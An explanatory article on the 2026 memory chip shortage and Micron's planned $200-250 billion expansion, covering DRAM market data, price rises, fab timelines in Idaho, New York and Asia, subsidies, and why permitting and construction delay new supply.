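# Micron's $200 billion expansion and why new memory factories cannot quickly end the 2026 shortage

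## What are memory chips, and why did they run short in 2026?

Memory chips hold data in computers, phones, cars and servers. They ran short in 2026 because builders of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) wanted more memory than existing factories could produce. Prices rose several-fold within a year, and makers of laptops and phones had to pay as much as the data center builders or go without enough chips. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that Micron Technology, the only American company among the three big makers, planned to spend $200 billion on new capacity. The first of the new factories would start producing in mid-2027, according to *Micron slides despite AI demand surge* (2026), a stock market note on the newspaper's report.

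### DRAM, NAND and HBM

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the fast working memory that holds a computer's running programs and the data they are using. Each cell of a DRAM chip stores one bit, a 0 or a 1, as a tiny electric charge on a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to the capacitor. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting every cell, and the data is lost when the power goes off. PCs and most servers use a type of DRAM called DDR, now in its fifth generation, DDR5. Phones use a low-power version called LPDDR, which some servers now use too.

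NAND flash memory stores data as electric charge trapped behind an insulating layer, so it keeps the data for years without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit. Phones store photos and apps in NAND, and it is also used in solid-state drives (SSDs), which have replaced spinning disks in most computers.

HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is DRAM in a different package. The maker stacks several DRAM chips, runs thousands of wires vertically through the silicon, and places the stack right beside an AI processor. HBM is built this way because an AI processor can do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory modules can supply the numbers. A bit of HBM also takes three times as much manufacturing capacity as a bit of DDR5, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). "Ordinary DRAM" below means all DRAM other than HBM.

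The industry measures its output in bits rather than chips because the capacity of each chip keeps growing. A gigabit is a billion bits, and eight gigabits make a gigabyte. A common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip therefore holds two gigabytes, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of these chips.

### Wafers, cleanrooms and process nodes

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with thin films, print patterns on them with light and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this cycle for weeks, until the wafer carries hundreds of chips. The maker then cuts the chips apart, tests them and packages them. The industry usually measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month.

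All of this happens in a cleanroom, a production floor where vibration is tightly controlled and the air is filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. The cleanroom's area limits how many machines fit, and therefore how many wafers the factory can make. A company with money and orders but no free cleanroom space can't raise output by buying more equipment. Micron was in this situation in December 2025, when it told investors that the industry needed more cleanroom space to meet demand and that the wait for it was getting longer worldwide.

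Memory makers can also increase supply by fitting more bits on each wafer. They do this by moving to a newer process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with smaller or more densely packed cells. Micron expected its newest DRAM node, 1-gamma, to provide most of the growth in its DRAM output in 2026. The supply of bits can therefore rise even when the number of wafers does not. It rises in most years, but in 2026 it rose by much less than buyers wanted.

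### Three companies make most of the DRAM

Micron and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, took 88% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026). The Chinese company CXMT had 9%, up from 5% a year before.

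The field is this small partly because entry is so expensive. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026) puts the price of a chip factory at $20 billion. Another reason is that DRAM is standardized. One maker's DDR5 module can generally replace another's, so makers compete on price, and those a process node behind earn less on every bit. Prices swing sharply, and weaker makers have tended to fail when prices were low. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Micron bought Elpida in 2013.

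The NAND market is less concentrated. Samsung also led this market in the third quarter of 2026, with 28% of revenue, but Choi (2026) counted six sizeable suppliers, including Japan's Kioxia and China's YMTC, in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*.

When the three main DRAM makers make the same decision at the same time, it affects the whole market. If they all cut back, hardly anyone else has the factories to make up the difference.

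### From slump to shortage

In 2022 and 2023, the memory makers all reduced production and put off investment because they were losing money. Sales of PCs and phones had fallen after the pandemic boom, customers had stocks of unused chips, and memory prices had collapsed. Fabs take years to build, so the cleanrooms that nobody started in 2023 were missing in 2025 and 2026.

Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* traces the price rise to the first half of 2025, when makers were discontinuing two older types of memory, DDR4 and its low-power counterpart, and the remaining buyers ran short. These first shortages had little to do with AI processors. Prices then rose for every kind of ordinary DRAM, and by the last quarter of 2025 server memory was driving most of the increase.

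Data center orders grew quickly in the second half of 2025, as Micron's forecasts show. In September, Micron expected the number of servers sold worldwide to grow by 10% in 2025; by December, it expected growth in the high teens. It also raised its estimate of that year's growth in DRAM demand, measured in bits, from the high teens to the low 20s. It now expected the HBM market to reach $100 billion, more than the entire DRAM market in 2024, by 2028, two years earlier than it had previously forecast.

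Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* estimates that a typical AI server has about eight times as much memory as a traditional one, and forecasts that spending on memory for AI servers will rise from $35–40 billion in 2025 to $175–190 billion by 2027. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory for its Stargate data centers. Press reports put the eventual need at up to 900,000 wafers a month, around 40% of world DRAM output. Letters of intent are not purchases, and OpenAI may never order all those wafers, but other large buyers could read the same reports and had reason to order early.

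Memory makers also had little stock left. They normally hold weeks' worth of finished chips, which they can ship when orders jump while production catches up. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) described DRAM makers' inventories as almost depleted by late November 2025. From then on, they could sell only roughly what they produced, so any further increase in demand raised prices.

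Memory prices could go very high before the biggest buyers stopped buying. A cloud company that has paid for a building, a power supply and thousands of processors can't use any of them without memory, so it will pay a lot for the last modules it needs. TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that tracks contract prices (the prices memory makers negotiate with large customers), reported in the same release that cloud companies were flexible about cost, which forced buyers in other industries to raise their own offers to get any chips.

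### The state of supply in February 2026

By the time the Journal's article appeared, the shortage covered nearly the whole memory market. Micron had told investors in December that it could not meet its customers' demand in any market segment. It had already agreed on price and volume for all the HBM it would produce in 2026. It expected industry supply to stay "substantially short of the demand for the foreseeable future".

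The size of the shortage is harder to determine. The most specific figure in circulation was that Micron could supply only 50 to 67% of current demand. According to *Micron slides despite AI demand surge*, this applies to specialized AI memory, not to all of Micron's sales. The figure is also second-hand, and Micron's prepared remarks from December contain no such ratio. Customers also often order more than they need during a shortage because they expect to receive only a fraction of it. The gap was real, but if customers did this, Micron was meeting a larger share of their actual needs than the figure suggests.

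Prices are firmer evidence because people paid them. TrendForce forecast in late February that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, in a release I-Connect007 carried as *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Counterpoint estimated that memory prices rose 80 to 90% that quarter, a figure GamesBeat reported before the quarter ended. Contract prices normally change far less than that in three months.

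In the quarter to the end of November 2025, Micron shipped only slightly more DRAM, measured in bits, than in the previous quarter, but its DRAM prices were about 20% higher. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, rose by 11 percentage points to 56.8%. The company told investors to expect about 68% in the following quarter.

### Prices have moved far more than volumes

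TrendForce's estimates track worldwide DRAM revenue over the following months. The first figure comes from its November 2025 release. The figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The two in between are calculated from the published growth rates.

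| Quarter | DRAM revenue, billions of dollars | Change on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 41.4 | +30.9% |
| Q4 2025 | about 54 | +29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | about 97 | about +81% |
| Q2 2026 | 154.7 | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | more than 192 | +24.5% |

Few people predicted this. In late 2025, Counterpoint Research expected the whole memory market, including both DRAM and NAND, to double to a little over $400 billion in 2026, but DRAM alone passed that figure within nine months.

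Almost all of the increase in revenue came from higher prices. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce had predicted that shipments would stay roughly flat and that the average DRAM price, including HBM, would rise 80 to 85%. Revenue then grew by about 81%, which is what the predicted price rise alone would have produced.

According to Counterpoint, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose by about 4%. Counterpoint counts shipments in bits, so increases in the capacity of each chip don't distort the comparison. Revenue was 4.69 times its level a year earlier, and 4.69 / 1.04 is about 4.5, so each bit appears to have brought in about 4.5 times as much money.

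However, the two percentages cover different periods. Revenue grew 369% from a year earlier, while shipments grew 4% from the preceding quarter, according to TMTPost's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the Counterpoint report. Shipments almost certainly grew by more than 4% over the full year, so 4.5 is somewhat too high. Micron forecast that the industry would ship about 20% more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. Using that figure gives 4.69 / 1.2, or about 3.9, so a fair estimate is that revenue per bit roughly quadrupled.

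Choi gives both yearly figures for NAND, so no such correction is needed. Revenue rose by around 400%, to about five times its former level, while shipments rose by 14%. Revenue per bit therefore rose to about 4.4 times its former level (5 ÷ 1.14). Some of that increase came from a change in what the makers sold rather than from higher prices for the same products. SK Hynix's average NAND price, for instance, rose by more than 20% in a single quarter while its shipments stayed flat, because it was selling more of the expensive drives for data centers.

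The contract price of one 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The eight chips in a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory would have cost about $70 at the first price and $384 at the second. The average price across all DRAM reached $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, compared with about $1 per gigabit for server modules at the peak of the last great boom, in 2018.

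Although the shortage grew out of AI demand, revenue from ordinary DRAM rose faster than revenue from HBM. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but DDR revenue rose by 500% and LPDDR revenue by almost 400%, so HBM's share of the DRAM market shrank, Le Monde Informatique reported. This may be partly because makers had sold HBM in advance at agreed prices, as Micron had, while ordinary DRAM was repriced every quarter. Counterpoint attributes it to a change in how data centers use AI. Software agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and searching files, rely on general-purpose processors as well as AI processors, and general-purpose processors use ordinary DRAM. According to Counterpoint, AI data centers used to have four AI processors for each general-purpose one and now have two. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, each general-purpose processor comes with up to 1.5 terabytes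 of DRAM, almost three times as much as in the previous generation.

As a result, cloud companies were seeking the same kinds of memory as PC and phone makers. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, TechRadar reported, in a quarter when the DRAM industry shipped more bits than in the previous quarter.

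## What is Micron building, and when will each site produce chips?

Micron is building or expanding factories in Idaho, New York, Virginia, Japan and Singapore. It expects the first entirely new one, in Boise, Idaho, to finish its first wafers in mid-2027. A second Boise factory should follow about a year and a half later, and the first New York factory in 2030. The $200 billion figure covers more than these factories, and Micron can still change its plans for a good part of that spending.

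### What the $200 billion was for

The $200 billion figure predates the Wall Street Journal's article. In June 2025, Micron (2025) announced plans to invest about $150 billion in American memory factories and $50 billion in American research and development. The factory money would pay for two fabs in Boise; up to four in Clay, New York, near Syracuse; the modernization of an existing fab in Manassas, Virginia; and equipment to package HBM in the United States. Only $30 billion of the $200 billion was new, and it was meant for the second Boise fab, the Manassas work and the HBM packaging.

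The $150 billion matters most for chip supply, because the $50 billion for research adds no wafers directly. Micron would probably spend much of the research money anyway. Its research costs were $1.91 billion in the quarter that ended in early September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). That is more than $7 billion a year worldwide, whereas $50 billion spread over ten years is $5 billion a year.

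The Journal put the spending at about $50 billion for Boise, $100 billion for New York and $9.6 billion for Hiroshima in Japan, or about $160 billion in total. Boise and New York together come to $150 billion, which matches Micron's figure for American factories, and research makes up the rest of the $200 billion. Hiroshima's $9.6 billion comes on top because it isn't in the United States. The Journal's list leaves out Manassas and the HBM packaging, whose costs are presumably small enough to be lost in rounding.

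The period the money covers is less clear, because Micron gave no end year in June 2025. When it first announced the New York site in October 2022, it described spending up to $100 billion over more than 20 years. The Boise spending comes much sooner, since both fabs there should be running by the end of 2028. Adding the two sums therefore combines money for this decade with money that Micron might not spend until the 2040s.

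### How much of it is committed

The announcement was a statement of intent. Despite its firm title, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *President Trump Secures $200B Investment from Micron Technology for Memory Chip Manufacturing* says only that Micron "plans to invest" the money. Bloomberg's *Micron Pledges $200 Billion Investment in US Manufacturing* placed the plan in a series of investment pledges by companies since Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Micron called the plan a "vision" and added that it would "continue to manage its supply growth consistent with market conditions". If memory prices collapse, it may therefore build later or build less, as it did in 2023.

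Some parts of the plan are much more certain than others. Construction has begun on both Boise fabs and the first New York fab, and the money already spent gives Micron a strong reason to finish them. Micron has also signed a multi-year supply agreement with ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used to print the finest patterns on a chip, according to a transcript of Micron's June 2026 investor call, *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026).

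By the end of September 2026, Micron had also signed 26 strategic customer agreements, multi-year contracts under which the buyer must take set volumes or pay for them anyway. Customers had backed these with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, according to *美光电话会*, 鲍奕龙's Chinese report with a translated transcript of that month's call. The contracts make it less risky for Micron to finish the fabs due in 2027 and 2028. They help less with New York, where the first fab should start in 2030, because most of them end that year and only a few run into 2031.

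The second, third and fourth New York fabs are the least certain parts of the plan. Micron has always said it would build "up to" four, so it could stop at two and still have done what it announced.

### From $200 billion to more than $250 billion

On July 9, 2026, the day it poured the first concrete in Clay, Micron announced in a release carried by I-Connect007 that it had raised its American investment plan to more than $250 billion through 2035. Reuters' *Micron boosts U.S. investment plan again, commits $250 billion through 2035* (2026) describes the investment as a plan, like the previous one, despite the word "commits" in its headline.

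The end year may matter more than the extra $50 billion. Micron first described New York as a project of more than 20 years, and the trade publication Manufacturing Dive still put the cost of that campus at $100 billion in July 2026. If Micron will now spend most of that money before 2036, it is building faster as well as spending more. Micron did say that it was accelerating its investments. Some of the extra $50 billion may therefore pay for work it had already planned for later, rather than for additional fabs. The New York plan was still for up to four fabs, according to Futurum's analyst note *Micron’s $250B U.S. Investment Finds Its Edge on Korea’s Memory Juggernaut* (2026).

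Micron also promised up to $3 billion for its American suppliers, including $500 million connected with GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese company that makes blank wafers. Reuters counted this as part of the $250 billion, but a Micron spokesperson told Manufacturing Dive that it was separate.

As part of the $200 billion plan, Micron wants to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States. It calls this a long-term goal and has not set a year for reaching it. When it announced the plan, it made all its leading-edge DRAM overseas.

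To make 40% of Micron's DRAM, its American fabs would have to produce two-thirds as much as its Asian ones (40 ÷ 60), so every expansion in Asia raises the amount it has to make at home. At Micron's present 21% share of the world market, that 40% would be about 8% of the world's DRAM. That would matter to an American government worried about a war or blockade around Taiwan, but the target covers where Micron makes its chips, not how many. Micron's *U.S. expansion* gives a more modest aim for quantity, which is to meet growing demand and "maintain share". A company that maintains its share grows as fast as the market, so the fabs would help to end the shortage only if its rivals expanded at a similar pace.

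### What Micron actually spends each year

Capital spending is a better guide than the pledges because it shows what Micron has paid for buildings and equipment. The figures below are for the whole company, including its sites in Asia. They are net of government incentives, so the factories cost somewhat more than the table suggests. Micron's fiscal year ends around the beginning of September.

| Fiscal year | When and how Micron gave the figure | Capital spending, billions of dollars |
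|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Actual, September 2025 | 13.8 |
| 2026 | Forecast before December 2025 | 18 |
| 2026 | Forecast, December 2025 | about 20 |
| 2026 | Forecast, March 2026 | more than 25 |
| 2026 | Actual, September 2026 | about 27.4 |
| 2027 | Forecast, March 2026 | more than 35 |
| 2027 | Forecast, September 2026 | more than 50 |

The 2025 figure is from Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025). The actual 2026 figure is the $89.7 billion in cash from Micron's operations minus the $62.3 billion left after capital spending, both of which 财联社 reported. The March forecasts are from Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). Micron said then that it would spend at least $25 billion in 2026 and more than $10 billion on top of that in 2027, which gives the "more than 35" in the table. By September it expected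 to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half.

Micron's capital spending rose throughout fiscal 2026, from $4.5 billion in the first quarter to $7.1 billion in the third and about $10.8 billion in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure is nearly four-fifths of what it spent in all of fiscal 2025. Capital spending still fell from 37% of revenue to 21%, because higher memory prices more than tripled revenue over the year.

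The purpose of the spending has also changed. When Micron raised its 2026 forecast from $18 billion to $20 billion, the increase was mainly for HBM and its newest DRAM node, and Micron expected it to help supply within the same calendar year. That kind of spending buys machines for existing cleanrooms. Most of the increase in fiscal 2027 will go toward building new fabs, according to 鲍奕龙's account of the September call. Much of the $50 billion will therefore produce no chips until late 2028 or later.

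The $250 billion looks affordable next to these numbers. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2035, it comes to $25 billion a year, part of which is for research. Micron spent slightly more than that on buildings and equipment worldwide in fiscal 2026, and it expects to spend at least twice as much in 2027. A year earlier, even the smaller plan looked hard to afford. At its 2025 rate of spending, Micron would have needed about eleven years to pay for $150 billion of factories, even if it had spent nothing in Asia.

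The difference is almost entirely due to the price of memory. Micron can pay for the fabs now under construction with the cash it is earning during the shortage. Whether it builds the later New York fabs depends on the price of memory around 2030, and by then new fabs from Micron and its rivals will be pushing prices down.

### Federal grants and the tax credit

The federal government subsidizes Micron's American construction through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Micron can receive $6.44 billion in grants for Clay, Boise and Manassas, according to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the program. Of this, $275 million is for Manassas. The rest supports the two Boise fabs and the first two in New York, but not a third or fourth there. The government pays in installments as Micron reaches agreed milestones. The agreement also limits share buybacks, which Micron plans to increase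 from December 9, 2026, two years after it signed.

The grants come to about 4% of the $150 billion, and the tax credit is worth far more. This credit, the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, refunds part of what a company spends to build and equip a US chip factory. The rate was 25% when Micron announced its plan in June 2025, and Micron was supporting a bill to raise it to 35% and extend the credit by four years. The tax law Congress passed the next month raised the rate to 35% but left out the extension, so under that law a company had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify.

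The credit for Boise would be worth at most $17.5 billion, nearly three times all of Micron's federal grants. That assumes all of the roughly $50 billion for Boise qualifies, and some costs won't. Both Boise fabs and the first New York fab are under construction, so they meet the deadline. The later New York fabs may miss it unless Congress extends the credit or the tax authorities treat the whole campus as one project. The deadline gave Micron a good reason to break ground in 2026, regardless of how much memory demand it expected in the 2030s.

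### The Boise campus

Micron is based in Boise and centers its research there. The campus covers 450 acres, the Journal reported, and each of the two new fabs will have about 600,000 square feet of cleanroom, roughly the area of ten American football fields. Crews have been blasting through basalt, a hard volcanic rock, to make way for the foundations.

The first fab's structure was complete by late 2025, with 70,000 tons of American steel in its frame. The first wafers were still about a year and a half away. In that time Micron has to finish the cleanroom, install and adjust the machines, and run wafers through a process that takes months.

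Micron chose to put the fabs beside its research laboratories because it develops new process nodes there. Engineers first get a node working on a small line, then move it to a large one, where slight differences between machines can ruin a process that seemed reliable. When both lines are on the same campus, the same people can work on both and carry test wafers between them. NIST expects this to shorten the time between developing a node and selling chips made with it. Neither NIST nor Micron has given a figure for the time saved.

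Micron announced the New York site in 2022 and added the second Boise fab to its plans only in 2025, but in June 2025 it said it expected the second Boise fab to come online first. Location helps explain the order, because Boise already had construction workers on site while New York was still going through environmental reviews.

### Dates for each site

Micron expects its first Boise fab to finish its first wafers in mid-2027 and its second to do so at the end of 2028. Micron told investors in September that a new fab usually needs several quarters after its first output before it contributes much, so the first Boise fab is unlikely to make a noticeable difference to supply before 2028. Some press reports in 2026 had both fabs at full output in 2027, which contradicts Micron's dates.

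The latest dates in this table come from Micron's September 2026 call, except the one for Manassas, which comes from the June call.

| Site | Product | Latest date | How the date has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manassas, Virginia | DDR4 | First production starts by June 2026 | Micron planned to begin the expansion in 2025 |
| Singapore, packaging | HBM stacks | First output early 2027 | In December 2025 Micron expected a meaningful contribution "in calendar 2027" |
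| Idaho 1 (Boise) | Leading-edge DRAM | First wafers mid-2027 | Second half of 2027 until December 2025 |
| Singapore, fab | NAND | First output second half of 2028 | On schedule in September 2026 |
| Idaho 2 (Boise) | Leading-edge DRAM | First wafers late 2028 | "Beyond 2028" in September 2025, end of 2028 since December 2025 |
| Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM on newer nodes | First output late 2028 | Micron gave no date in December 2025 |
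| New York 1 (Clay) | Leading-edge DRAM | First wafers 2030 | 2030 since at least December 2025 |

The dates have mostly held or moved earlier, which is unusual for projects of this size, but the gains are small. Idaho 1 moved from the second half of 2027 to the middle of the year, a gain of between a few weeks and six months. Idaho 2's schedule may not have changed. In September 2025, Micron had only begun to design the fab and said it would provide additional capacity beyond 2028, which is also consistent with finishing the first wafers in the last weeks of 2028.

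After Idaho 1 starts in mid-2027, Micron opens no other newly built DRAM fab until late 2028. Any added output in between must come from Idaho 1, better use of its older fabs, and a factory it bought in Tongluo, Taiwan, which should be shipping meaningful volumes by mid-2027.

### What the sites outside Boise will add

Several of the projects will add less DRAM than their cost might suggest. The Singapore packaging plant is the earliest of the new facilities, and Micron said in September that its cleanroom was ahead of schedule. But the plant makes no DRAM; it stacks and connects chips made elsewhere, which allows Micron to sell more of its wafers as HBM. That helps makers of AI processors but does not increase the total number of wafers, and HBM uses up wafers faster than ordinary DRAM does. Micron also plans to package HBM in the United States, but only after it completes the second Idaho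 fab, so probably not before 2029.

In Hiroshima, Micron is expanding an existing fab. It broke ground in the summer of 2026, with support from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and described the new cleanroom as a way to support the move to newer process nodes. A newer node generally needs more processing steps, and so more machines and floor space, for the same number of wafers. Without the extra space, Micron would have to process fewer wafers in Hiroshima each time it upgraded. The new building will raise the supply of bits, and Micron also expects some increase in the scale of production, but the expansion will add less output than a new fab of the same size would.

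The new Singapore fab will make only NAND, so it won't relieve the shortage of DRAM.

Manassas is already producing chips, but on the 1-alpha node, two generations behind the 1-gamma node that Micron is now expanding. Its DDR4 goes to makers of cars, aircraft, industrial machinery, medical devices and military equipment. These customers often keep the same chip in a product for many years, so Manassas may matter more to them than Boise does. It makes almost no difference to cloud companies or laptop makers that need DDR5.

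### New York: 2029 or 2030?

Sources disagree about when New York will produce its first chips. 박지은 (2026) gave 2029 in *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*, a Korean report on the July concrete pour. Micron had told investors in December 2025 that it expected New York to provide supply "in 2030 and beyond", and at the end of September 2026 it said that it expected the first wafers in 2030. The 2030 date is the better figure because it is more recent and comes from the company building the site.

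The concrete pour was more than three months ahead of plan, which may be where the hope of 2029 came from. But the site had started late. In June 2025 Micron expected to begin preparing the ground that year, and it broke ground in January 2026. Micron has not moved its date in response to the early pour, and the lead could disappear during the years of work that remain.

By July 2026, Micron had hired Bechtel to manage procurement and construction, and Jacobs to work on the design. Micron had directed about $675 million to contractors based in New York, according to Futurum, which is less than 1% of the $100 billion planned for the New York campus. That figure excludes any payments to firms from elsewhere, but nearly all of the campus budget, the largest single item in both the $200 billion and the $250 billion plans, remains to be spent.

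## Why does it take years to build a memory fab?

A memory fab takes years to build because many of the steps must be done in order. A company needs permits before it can clear land, firm ground before it can pour foundations, and a clean building with power, water and gases before it can run its first machine. Micron announced its New York site in October 2022, broke ground in January 2026 and expects the first wafers in 2030, so applications, studies and permits took more than three years before construction began. The Boise project is going faster, mainly because Micron already owned a campus there. More money can bring some of the dates forward, but so far only by months for Micron.

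### The work, in order

The most detailed public account of the work is the *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025), written by the CHIPS Program Office, which awards the federal chip grants, and a county agency. Micron later pushed back the fab dates, so the end of construction shown in the table comes from the final version of the study, as reported by Construction Briefing. The dates for power, gas and wastewater come from the June 2025 plans and may also have changed.

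| Stage | Dates in New York | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for grants | June 2023 to December 2024 | A chosen site |
| Environmental review | July 2023 to December 2025 | A fairly detailed design |
| Ground preparation | From January 2026 | Wetland and wildlife permits |
| Foundations, shell and cleanroom | July 2026 to the third quarter of 2030 | Firm, level ground |
| Electricity supply | Late 2025 to 2027 | State approval of the power lines |
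| Gas supply | Late 2025 to 2028 | A federal wetlands permit |
| Wastewater plant | 2026 to 2029 | County design work |

Few sites suit a fab, which needs a large plot with little vibration from earthquakes, highways or railways, plus a lot of water and power. A leading-edge fab can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In New York, Micron didn't have to assemble the land plot by plot, because Onondaga County's development agency had already bought 1,339 acres for an industrial park. The agency had also studied the environmental effects of such a park in 2021.

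The soil in Clay is too weak to carry large buildings, so Micron plans to dig out 1.5 million cubic yards of soil and bring in 9 million cubic yards of fill for all four fabs. Hauling in the fill would take about 600,000 trips by trucks that carry 15 cubic yards each. Micron therefore planned a rail spur beside the site, where crews could unload 60 rail cars a day, and a conveyor to move the fill over the road. The spur alone would take about seven months to build.

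Crews then drill piers into the bedrock and pour concrete slabs. They put up a precast concrete structure from the bottom up, and start on each floor's pipes, ducts and wiring as soon as they have enclosed it. The foundations, shell and other outside work take roughly a year for each fab. The June 2025 schedule allowed two years from the start of work on a fab until it could receive machines, so the inside takes about another year. It allowed two and a half years for the first fab, including the initial ground preparation.

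The inside takes so long because the cleanroom is a small part of what Micron has to build. Each New York fab would have 600,000 square feet of cleanroom and another 600,000 for the equipment that keeps it running. Around the fab, Micron would build an electrical yard, water treatment plants, chemical stores, a building for cooling and compressed air, and a plant that separates nitrogen, oxygen and argon from the air. Based on the areas in the draft study, these facilities would cover about twice as much ground as the fab. The water for rinsing wafers has to be far purer than drinking water, and contamination in a pipe can ruin chips, so contractors also have to clean and test the systems before production starts.

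VerWey estimates that the building shell accounts for 20 to 40% of the cost of a new fab. Most of the rest is spent on machines. Constructing the building takes up a much larger share of the schedule. Under the June 2025 plan, the first New York fab would have started operating only about nine months after it was ready for equipment.

### Which steps can overlap

Utilities can build their connections while Micron builds the fab, and sometimes a temporary fix is enough. The county didn't expect to finish its new industrial wastewater plant until 2029, so it planned extra treatment at an existing plant to let Micron test machines before then. After minor upgrades, the existing water system could also supply the 7.85 million gallons a day that the first fab would use.

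The second fab would raise that to 17.4 million gallons and need much more work, ending with a 22-mile water main that the water authority planned to finish in 2034. Micron then hoped to open the fab in 2030, but has since moved the opening to late 2033, according to TrendForce, which is closer to the water main's planned completion.

On a campus with several fabs, one crew can build the shell of the next fab while another fits out the previous one. Some permits can also come late. In July 2026, the month the first concrete was poured, New York's environmental regulator was still taking public comments on a dam safety permit for the site (NYSDEC, 2026).

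Other steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Micron couldn't cut down trees or fill wetlands without permits, no matter how much of the design it had finished. It also can't install sensitive machines in a building where other crews are still making dust.

### What filled the three years before construction in New York

Micron (2023) told residents in a fact sheet that the next step before building was an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of a project's likely effects and the alternatives to it. Federal and New York law each required one, and the agencies wrote a single document to satisfy both.

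The environmental review under state law began in July 2023, nine months after the announcement, when Micron had applied to the county for financial help. The county took until December to settle what the study should cover. The Army Corps of Engineers opened the federal review in March 2024, and the CHIPS Program Office took it over a month later. The draft came out in June 2025. Residents and agencies could comment until August 11, the county approved the final version on November 7, and the federal government completed its decision on December 16, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. The state and federal reviews together took 29 months, more than half of which went into writing and revising the study, from April 2024 into the autumn of 2025.

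In 2017, a White House advisory council estimated that permits for larger American fabs could take 12 to 18 months, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Air pollution permits were the main obstacle then. The CHIPS Act added another, because federal funding can bring a project under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal environmental review. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned of this before Congress approved the funding.

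Congress later exempted some chip projects from that review, but Micron would have faced a federal review in Clay even without a grant, because it also needed the Army Corps's permission to fill wetlands. If the exemption had applied to the grant, the Corps would have taken the review back or shared it with the Department of Commerce, according to an Environmental Protection Agency briefing paper (EPA 2025).

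Much of the work concerned wetlands. Micron planned to destroy about 200 acres and offered to create twice as much elsewhere, the local reporter Buley found. In December 2025, the state issued nine environmental permits covering wetlands, endangered species and six projects to create or restore wetlands, according to CNYBJ, a Syracuse business newspaper. In all, the draft study lists more than 30 permits, approvals and consultations, from federal wetland permits to a zoning change by the town board.

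Wildlife rules also limited when Micron could cut trees. It had to finish by March 31 because of the endangered Indiana bat, according to ConstructConnect's *Micron Megafab Moves Toward Construction as State Environmental Permits Approved*. Micron broke ground on January 16, which left it about ten weeks. If the permits had arrived three months later, it would probably have had to wait until the next winter.

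The grid connection needed its own approval. New York's Public Service Commission approved the underground 345-kilovolt lines and the first phase of a substation expansion on October 16, 2025, in a case that had opened in 2024. ENR's *New York Greenlights Power Link for Micron’s $100B Megafab* reported that nobody opposed the application. Approval still took most of two years for a power line less than two miles from the substation.

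### Permits explain only part of New York's delay

When Micron announced the site in 2022, it planned to start construction in 2024. By June 2025, the planned start had moved to the end of that year, so the approvals had already delayed the project by a year or more.

The final study moved the dates again. Construction of the first fab would start half a year later, in the second quarter of 2026 instead of the fourth quarter of 2025, and end two and a quarter years later, in the third quarter of 2030 instead of the second quarter of 2028. Most of the delay in finishing came from a longer estimate of construction time, which rose from two and a half years to more than four.

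In a statement carried by the local public radio station, WRVO (2025), Micron said it had based the new dates on how long chip companies were taking to build other new fabs in the United States. The county executive, Ryan McMahon, told reporters that chip companies were running short of workers and that an American fab was taking three to four years to build, according to a news report copied on the industry forum SemiWiki.

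Part of the extra time may be a safety margin. McMahon also said that Micron wanted flexibility, and the company and the government had amended their funding agreement to give Micron two more years to start the first two fabs. Work has since run ahead of plan, but the first wafer is still due in 2030, the date a company manager gave the county in May (Nehme, 2026, *Micron NY Update*).

### Why Boise is faster

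Micron announced its first new Boise fab in September 2022 and expects its first wafers in mid-2027, less than five years later. Its New York project, announced a month after Boise, is expected to take about eight years to reach the same point.

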